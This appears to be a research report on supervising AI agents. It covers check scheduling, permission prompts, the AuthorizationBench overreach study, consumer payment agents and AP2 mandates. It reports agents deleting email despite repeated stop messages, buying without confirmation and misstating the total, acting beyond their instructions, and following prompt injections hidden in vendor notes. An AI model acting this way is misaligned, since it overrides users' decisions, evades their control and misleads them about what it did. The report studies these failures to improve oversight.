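In a task with many steps, a designer also has to decide when the user should check the agent's work. Checking every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may find that step 2 went wrong and the agent has to redo everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looks for the schedule of checks that takes the least time overall.

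The researchers began by watching eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip. When the result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The mathematical model follows the same pattern. Each step has its own chance of success, and one failure makes every later step wrong. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task includes the time for that check, plus one of the following, weighted by its probability:

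- If every step up to j is right, the expected time to complete the steps after j.
- If the first mistake is at step m, the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, correct the mistake and redo steps m to j, plus the expected time for what then remains.

If the user last verified step i and each later step succeeds with probability q, the chance that the first mistake is at step m is q^(m − i − 1) × (1 − q). The program works backwards from the end of the task, trying every position for the next check and keeping the one that takes the least time. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, it is best to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

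Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent went wrong early. In those cases, the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

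The savings would probably be smaller with a reliable agent. All the paired runs contained a mistake, but a reliable agent would finish many tasks without one, and extra checks on those tasks would only take time. The model also assumes that users who look at a wrong result will recognise that it is wrong. In the earlier observations, people failed to identify the mistake in 5 of 40 tasks, and catch rates in the approval experiments were much lower. The test with people did not compare the calculated schedule with a simpler one, such as a single check halfway through.

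The model minimises time, so it treats a wrong shopping item and a wrong payment alike if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. A designer could use the expected-loss rule to decide which actions always need approval, and the timing model to decide where to place checks among the other actions.

Questions about what the user wants are even more sensitive to timing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent later. On one set of tool-using tasks, they counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

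| When the agent got the missing information | The goal was missing | A data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 40% | 33% |
| **10% of the way through** | 78% | 46% |
| **50% of the way through** | 44% | 36% |
| **90% of the way through** | 39% | 25% |

The groups of tasks were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly everything it does, while an agent that lacks a data source can do other work or find the source itself. In a separate test where the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better timing. An agent booking a hotel should ask whether quiet matters more than price before it starts searching, but it can ask for the guest's car registration much later.

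### What the prompt should show

Even a well-timed permission prompt can omit information the user needs to decide. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the rows they wanted to withhold.

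Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about proposals of this and simpler kinds, using one of four screens:

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional prompt** | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| **Exact action** | The description plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
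| **Full log** | The exact action, the user's original restriction and all earlier steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| **Summary of consequences** | The same facts as the log, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice case, the summary showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It linked to the supporting steps, but the person had to judge whether the action broke the restriction.

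Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log, which contained the same facts, is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary may therefore have made no difference to unsafe approvals, although it saved people about five seconds per decision. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

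Whether a fuller screen is worth the extra time depends on how common errors are. This example again uses the $500 loss and the $10 cost of a mistaken refusal, and assumes that 16 seconds of attention cost 50 cents. If 1% of actions are wrong, these approval rates give a net benefit of about $0.93 per action for the conventional prompt and $1.37 for the summary. If only 0.5% are wrong, they give a net loss of about $0.20 per action for the conventional prompt and $0.53 for the summary. People would probably behave differently if bad proposals were that rare. Still, the calculation is a reason to reserve detailed screens for actions that could cause large losses.

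The facts shown to the user should come from the software that carries out the action, because an agent's own account can be wrong. A hotel's confirmation screen, for example, should take the date and price from the reservation system. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a restaurant order, but the cart held only two. Such mismatches were the most frequent agent error in Zhou and colleagues' first study. In one case, the log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

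A convincing account of the process can also make a wrong result harder to notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. In the paper's small comparison of three displays, participants noticed the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps.

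A summary of consequences can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where each file came from. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A user would see nothing alarming in the seven it missed. When the software blocked actions itself, it reduced one agent's runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

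Users also need more options than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can return control to the user to change the details of an action before it runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. A guest who refuses a room above a nightclub may object to that room or to the entire street, and the agent's next search will depend on which.

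### Plans, prompts, takeover and undo

Different ways of supervising an agent catch different mistakes. A user can approve a plan beforehand, approve individual actions, interrupt the work or undo it afterwards.

| | What it can catch | An example where it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Approving a plan** | A misunderstood goal, such as a plan to search other hotels when the guest wants to stay at this one | While preparing the plan, the agent has already emailed six hotels about the guest's medical needs. |
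| **Approving each action** | A wrong date, price or recipient | The agent asks before paying for the new room, but it has already cancelled the old one. |
| **Pausing or taking over** | A mistake that develops on the screen, such as a search in the wrong city | The agent pays while the guest is making coffee. |
| **Undoing afterwards** | A mistake that shows only in the result, such as two rooms for the same night | The guest notices after the free-cancellation deadline. |

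Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, which suggests that people engage more with plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people did not improve as much at stopping the problematic actions that still occurred.

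A plan can also give people the wrong amount of confidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then oversaw each step. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, taking part in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Plans also leave out whatever the agent has yet to discover, for example that only non-refundable rooms remain. When the agent discovers something like this, it should ask the user again.

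Approving each action lets the user see such details, but it requires them to remember a lot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver must keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and that current interfaces support this poorly. Combining linked actions in one prompt would help. If the guest sees the cancellation and the new payment together, they can refuse both and keep the old room.

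Taking over works only if the user is watching, but many people use browser agents partly so that they can do something else while the agent works. Six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues observed said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Combining several methods may also add less protection than it seems to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely.

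User controls may achieve little by themselves. Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising browser agents, lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Twelve people used it in the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Nothing irreversible happened, so the approval step couldn't help, and people didn't notice the mistakes in time to use the other controls.

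Undoing an action requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. The paper recommends checkpoints that cover other actions as well as code changes. But restoring an old checkpoint can also cause damage. If a hotel restores yesterday's booking list to remove one mistake, it will also lose every booking guests have made since.

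Designers can often keep an action reversible by changing the order of its steps. The hotel agent could book the new room at a refundable rate, show it to the guest and cancel the old room only after the guest agrees. If the guest dislikes the new room or never answers, they still have the original booking.

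## How often agents exceed what the user authorised

Booking the new room first protects the guest only if the agent waits for an answer before it cancels the old one. Plans, prompts and checkpoints all depend on the agent stopping where the user expects. Agents sometimes continue past that point, and a large test published in October 2026 gives some idea of when.

### What the user has delegated

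*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the law of agency. In American law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". Software can't agree to this arrangement as a person can, but a user who gives an AI agent a task is in much the same position as a principal. Delegated authority is whatever the user has allowed the agent to do on their behalf.

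An instruction usually authorises more than it spells out. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel room expects it to give the hotel their name and arrival date. But the agent would exceed its authority if it also posted a bad review of their previous hotel, even if the review did no harm.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few emails. Emily checks at once and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing of value. The agent still overreached, because she had asked only for suggestions.

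Small changes to the story show how overreach differs from error and from harm.

| What Emily's agent does | Overreach? | Error? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests deleting a promotion | No | No | No |
| Suggests deleting a signed contract | No | Yes | Only if Emily agrees |
| Deletes a promotion | Yes | No | No |
| Deletes a signed contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent is technically able to delete email in all four cases, so that ability doesn't make a deletion authorised, just as a key that opens every room on a hotel floor doesn't entitle the cleaner to read the guests' letters.

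The third case counts as overreach because Emily asked for suggestions so that she could make the decisions, and she found out about the deletions only because she looked. She would probably have deleted the promotions herself, and people often accept an assistant's initiative, as most of Yan's participants did with the unrequested call to the airport. But an agent that deletes mail on a correct guess may later delete a contract on a wrong one, and at work she may have to answer for what it does. A count of overreach therefore measures how often the agent took a decision that belonged to the user, not how often the user was harmed.

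It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has exceeded what the user authorised. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a performer asked an AI agent to send the dates of past shows to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, plus a short memo. A human judge thought this went too far, but an AI judge regarded the extra details as ordinary context.

### Summer Yue's inbox

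A request very similar to Emily's went badly in February 2026. Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she helped make AI systems do what people intend. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini at home and took instructions through a messaging app. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she had it work on her real one. She asked what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

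Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and her screenshot of the conversation. The agent began running commands to clear the inbox, one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes by hand (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deleted emails at more than 200.

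Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and everything the agent reads counts towards the limit, including the emails. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when a conversation approaches that limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary. The full history stays on disk but is no longer passed to the model. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait. The model would then still have had the task of clearing the inbox, but not the condition attached to it.

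Her explanation fits how the software works, but it isn't proven. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember". This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question may have put the instruction back into the model's context, and a model's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate. Only the summary the model was working from could settle the question.

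The reason the attempts to stop the agent failed is clearer. OpenClaw's software treated the single word "stop" as an order to abort, as someone pointed out in a reply to Yue included in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026). She never sent that word by itself, so her messages presumably reached the model as more text to consider. PC Gamer found this odd enough to wonder whether the incident was real. In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers evidently tried to fix the problem by adding "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not list "Stop don't do anything".

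Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, those weeks could not have exposed this fault.

### An instruction and a limit

Yue's instruction to wait and her later messages had the same weakness, because each relied on the model to read and follow it. An instruction is part of the text a model uses to work out what to do next. The model can lose the instruction from that text, misread it, or give more weight to something else there. A limit, by contrast, is a rule that the surrounding software enforces by checking every command before running it, whatever the model has read or forgotten. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness behind other failures, including deleted company databases, where users had typed a prohibition into the same channel as their ordinary requests.

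OpenClaw's documented settings let a user block all commands on the computer, allow only those on a list, or allow everything, and separately choose how often the software asks for approval. The default for a single trusted user is to allow everything and never ask, which OpenClaw describes as a deliberate choice about convenience. Yue may have changed these settings, and the documentation may have changed since February. But if the software had required approval for every command, each deletion would have waited for her answer even after the software lost the instruction.

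Approving every command would also have meant approving every search, and people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them. Read-only access to the mailbox would have suited her request better. The agent could then have read everything and made any suggestion, but the mail service would have blocked deletions. A model used as an interface gives similar protection if its list of typed commands includes "suggest deletion" but not "delete".

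After the incident, the agent said it would save Yue's request as a permanent rule. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote the rule to a memory file whose contents survive compaction. The rule is therefore less likely to be lost, but it is still an instruction, which works only if the model reads and follows it.

Software limits are cruder than the authority people have in mind. They can stop an agent from sending any email, or from writing to anyone outside a list of hotels, but they can't easily determine whether a message to a permitted hotel should mention the guest's medical condition. An agent that needs broad access to be useful will always be able to do some things its user never agreed to, so it matters how often it does them.

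### Overreach in 6,864 runs

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed what the user authorised with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in a simulated environment. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, taken from forums, news reports, research papers and legal and policy documents. They turned each case into a task, then produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software.

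For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would count as overreach. No access controls blocked those actions, but the agent could always finish the job without taking them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that overreached, but never volunteered a warning. An AI judge then read the record of each run to decide whether the agent had overreached. In a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with a human on 97.

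The test covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts. Each model ran at both settings in three harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands. There were 24 configurations and 6,864 runs in total.

Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness (the software surrounding the model). The harness also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third, so a figure for a model alone doesn't describe the product somebody uses.

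An agent's success at the task was no guide to whether it had kept within its authority.

| | Kept within its authority | Overreached | Share that overreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finished the task** | 5,118 | 1,209 | 19.1% |
| **Did not finish** | 431 | 106 | 19.7% |

In one unfinished run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps. But most overreach came from agents that did what the user wanted and also did something they weren't authorised to do. A company that judges its agents by completed tasks would count those runs as successes.

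The overall rate of overreach was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but two of the four models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The other two models hardly changed. Extra reasoning may help a model notice a boundary, but it may also help it justify crossing one, and the test can't separate these explanations.

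Agents were not much more careful when overreaching would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether such harm would result, they overreached in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Tasks with no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach, which a test that measured only damage would have missed.

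Overreach was also fairly repeatable. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, giving 720 combinations of agent and task. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of the combinations would have shown it at least once in three attempts, but only 24.3% did. The 30 tasks may not match the full set, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that particular agents overreach in particular situations. A company could therefore find many of the problems by testing its agent in the situations it expects the agent to face.

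### Ordinary pressures and planted instructions

Each task included something that might lead the agent to do more than the user had authorised. In most tasks, this was an ordinary feature of working life. The user's request might not make clear where to stop, or an urgent-looking item might appear beside the one the user had mentioned. The permitted route might take more steps than a shortcut, or somebody with no authority might describe the forbidden action as reasonable. When a guest asked the hotel agent to change a room, for example, it might also pay an unpaid restaurant bill listed next to the booking.

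In 118 of the tasks, the pressure was malicious. It came from prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that looks like an instruction in the emails, web pages or documents an agent reads. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the outside content as text, and has no wholly reliable way to tell which words have the user's authority. Some of the planted texts in AuthorizationBench contained orders to take a particular action, and others imitated a policy or an approval to make it look as if the user had already agreed.

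In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, compared with 17.6% with planted instructions. All four models overreached more under ordinary pressure, although for GLM 5.3 the difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that developers train models to resist planted instructions, but there is nothing suspicious about an unpaid bill or a helpful colleague.

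Planted instructions may be at least as dangerous despite their lower rate, because the test used fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can rewrite one that fails and try it on thousands of agents. An attacker also chooses the action that does the most damage or brings in the most money, while an agent that has misread a vague request may only tidy a folder that the user wanted left alone. Still, the figures show that much of the problem would remain if attackers were kept out. A software limit such as read-only access prevents a deletion whether it was prompted by a criminal, a colleague or the agent's own guess.

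### Agents that ask first

Agents asked the simulated user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The rate was about a third lower when agents asked, but asking may not be the cause, so instructing every agent to ask more might not reduce overreach.

Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that asking made the agents overreach less, and there are reasons to agree. The agents chose when to ask, so other factors could explain the association. An obvious boundary may both prompt a question and make a task easier to handle properly. Some models may also be more cautious in general, and so both ask more and overreach less. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the area of the task. They did not adjust for the individual task, so differences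 between tasks in the same area could still explain part of it.

In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, the agent asked only after it had first overreached. The 14.0% therefore isn't the rate at which agents overreach after asking a question.

Without those 214 runs, 99 of the remaining 2,034 runs with a question (about 5%) included an overreach. This much lower rate is misleading because the agents in this group had all reached their first question without overreaching, so they had already got through part of the task safely. Comparing them with agents that never asked is therefore biased in their favour.

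An experiment could settle the question by repeating the same tasks and randomly choosing the runs in which the agent must consult the user before acting. Even then, the benefit might not carry over to ordinary use, because the simulated user always answered, had exact requirements and refused every overreach it was told about. Real people approve many such actions when an agent asks.

### Why one in five is not an everyday rate

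Zhang and colleagues' data don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built every task from a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, or from a variation on one, and put pressure on the agent each time. In 41% of the tasks, that pressure was a planted instruction, which most everyday requests don't involve. We can learn a good deal from these tests about how agents behave in such situations, but we can't use them to estimate how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use.

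Other features of the test could make the figure too low. The judge looked only for actions the researchers had listed in advance, so it would have missed any other overreach. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, which left little time for the kind of forgetting Yue suspected. The models are also no longer the newest. The test is better suited to comparing agents and situations, since every configuration faced the same 286 tasks.

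### What people report

Measuring how often agents exceed their authorisation in everyday use would require a record of ordinary tasks, including those that went well. Two taxonomies from autumn 2026 draw on real events, but both start from reports of problems, so they can't provide that rate.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. It found 6,623 such failures and used a model to sort them into 23 categories. In 7.5% of the failures, the agent had taken on work outside the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a serious step without asking. Adding agents that bypassed security controls, stepped outside their role or gave other agents too much power brings the total for overreach to about 14%. Ignoring an explicit instruction is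 a separate category (13.0%), though some of those cases would probably count as overreach too. The most common failure was an agent that kept running without making progress (15.4%).

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents from two public databases, which draw mainly on press coverage, into 12 kinds of failure. One incident could belong to several kinds. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The user was involved at every step in 170 of those, so even a simple tool can overreach. One image editor, asked to make an Asian student's photograph look more professional, lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

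Greater autonomy can extend the damage to people who never used the system. In another incident, an agent exploring a booking service's API removed a stranger from a waiting list to see what it could do. When asked to reverse this, the agent said that it couldn't restore the person's place.

The shares of about 14% and 38% measure different things, because each is a share of reported failures and different kinds of failure get reported in each source. A journalist is more likely to write about a deleted inbox than about an agent stuck in a loop, while a programmer paying for the loop may well complain about it on Reddit. To check how far their counts could be trusted, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had met. The ranking of failures by how often they appeared on Reddit was essentially unrelated to the ranking by how many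 of these users had experienced them, although agents that kept running without getting anywhere were high in both.

The same users thought the most serious failures, including acting without permission and getting round security controls, were also the hardest to notice. If they are right, reports will miss some of the worst overreach. They often proposed changing an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, but across all the failures their most common remedy was to change the agent's instructions.

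The Reddit posts also record the opposite fault, in which an agent asks for permission it doesn't need. This made up 1.2% of the failures, against 4.2% for acting without asking, and the users rated it among the least serious, at 1.9 out of 5. People may not bother to post about an unnecessary question. Wang and colleagues have no category for it because they kept only incidents that had done some harm. AuthorizationBench doesn't directly penalise it either. An agent that checked with the user before every step could get an excellent score, within the limits on time and turns, although few people would want to use it.

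## Agents that buy and act for consumers

A company that sells an agent to the public has to weigh the risk of the agent acting without permission against the annoyance of it asking too often. This is hard for shopping because most purchases are routine, but every mistake costs the customer money.

### A dozen eggs for $31

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. Geoffrey Fowler's Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes Operator skipping that step within weeks of its release.

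Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it access to his grocery service accounts, which had his credit cards on file. Operator found a carton for $5.99, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it went to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had chosen eggs at $13.19. A tip, a priority fee and charges for delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

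OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so his case was presumably not the only one. The confirmation seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was about to buy something. Nothing else prevented the purchase, because Instacart already had Fowler's card and needed no further approval from him.

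### Where current products stop to ask

OpenAI's main consumer agents are now called dots. They take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments that match a budget, and can arrange travel and schedule meetings. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts the refund request only after the user approves. ChatGPT Agent, which asked for approval at checkout, is no longer available.

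OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments on 13 November 2026. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The agent never receives the card details and pays with a token that stands in for the card. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises the security check for every purchase.

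Confirmation is much safer here than inside the model, since a dot that fails to ask still cannot supply the user's fingerprint. But the check covers only purchases that go through Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December, the day OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US, it also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, as Instacart kept Fowler's. A purchase on such a site might not need Wallet, in which case confirmation would depend on OpenAI's other safeguards.

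OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, but it has changed course on shopping before. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products (Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026)). Some retailers ban agents from their sites, which limits where agents can shop. Amazon's rival product, Alexa for Shopping, can buy items for customers who give it permission.

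Anthropic has moved away from having users routinely approve Claude's actions. On 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends automated review from programmers to people who use Claude for everyday tasks.

Anthropic's published safety data cover only Claude Code. An automated reviewer that recognises a dangerous shell command may not recognise an email that reveals too much or a booking for the wrong week. The most relevant evidence for consumers is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read, trying to cause financial fraud, password theft and similar harm. They ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in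 auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less evidence than testing ten different ones, and the test did not cover mistakes that agents make when nobody is attacking them.

The two companies' choices conflict less than they appear to. Payments are infrequent, expensive to get wrong and easy for customers to understand, so it makes sense to have a person check them. An agent's other actions are far more numerous, and people would soon give little attention to a prompt for each one. Anthropic did not explain how its reviewer would treat purchases, where the difference between the two approaches matters most.

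### One purchase through Google's protocol

A user who approves a purchase with a fingerprint in the ChatGPT app gives OpenAI evidence of agreement, but the shop and the bank need evidence too. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for producing that evidence. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, is now developing the protocol further.

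AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of someone who wants a particular pair of shoes. Suppose a runner asks an agent to buy the shoes now and stays to approve the order:

1. The agent fills a cart. The shop puts its digital signature on the finished order, so any later change to the items or the price will show.
2. The agent sends the details to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code. The runner sees the shoes, the price and the card, and approves with a fingerprint.
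3. The approval creates two signed documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate authorises this order, and the payment mandate authorises the charge. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from its contents, which ties them to that order and no other.
4. The company holding the runner's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart, and its payment processor checks that the payment matches the order.
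5. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A mandate is in effect a typed command that the user has signed. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires deterministic code to do all the checking, even at a company that uses a model for the rest of its work. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The agent can therefore choose the shoes, but the code checks whether the payment matches what the runner signed.

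Now suppose the runner wants the shoes only if the price drops below $100, and doesn't want to wait around for the drop. The agent first repeats back its understanding of what the runner wants. The runner then signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. These mandates also specify the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the price drops, the agent completes the order and signs the final mandates itself.

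| | The runner is present | The runner is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **What the runner signs** | The finished order and the payment | Conditions, such as the shoe, a $100 limit and the card to use |
| **Who signs the final order** | The runner | The agent, with its own key |
| **What the shop's code checks** | That the order is the one the runner signed | That the order meets the runner's conditions |
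| **The last chance to stop a mistake** | The approval screen | The shop or the card provider can call the runner back |

The shop may call the runner back if it can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, for example because the runner described the shoes without naming a model. The agent may present the same open mandate again only if the previous attempt was rejected, which should keep it from buying a second pair.

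An absent runner's agent is unsupervised, but it works inside limits that other companies' software enforces, which Operator did not.

### What the record cannot prove

After the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the runner signed, what the shop offered and what the runner paid. None of the companies involved can later change its part of the record undetected.

Suppose the runner had asked for shoes under $100 for a road marathon, but the agent turned this into "running shoes, size 9, under $100" and bought a pair for muddy trails. Every signature would be valid and every condition met. The record would be excellent evidence that the runner approved those conditions, but not that they captured what the runner wanted, because no field mentioned the marathon. The bank customer who paid the wrong Sam had the same problem.

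A shop could fairly reply that the runner saw the conditions and signed them. But people often miss errors on approval screens, and a missing condition is harder to spot than a wrong one. AP2's specification leaves it to others to resolve such disputes and to set how long companies must keep the records.

Other disputes arise because there is no shared record. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the shopper's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to what the shopper asked the agent to do. The shopper may have given the agent access to the account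 weeks earlier, and the shop sees only that the access is still valid.

AP2 would help here if the shop required it, because a shopper who only wanted a search would not have signed a mandate. Few payments work that way yet. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework to change this.

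The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records that link the instruction, the agent's actions, the order and the charge across companies.

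### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Customers' protection under payment law depends mainly on whether they authorised the payment. The law protects them well against thieves but much less against an assistant that chose badly.

US law limits a cardholder's loss to $50 if a thief uses a stolen credit card. For a stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report thefts within 60 days of the statement that shows them can lose more. In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 limit the loss to £35 unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The equivalent EU limit is €50.

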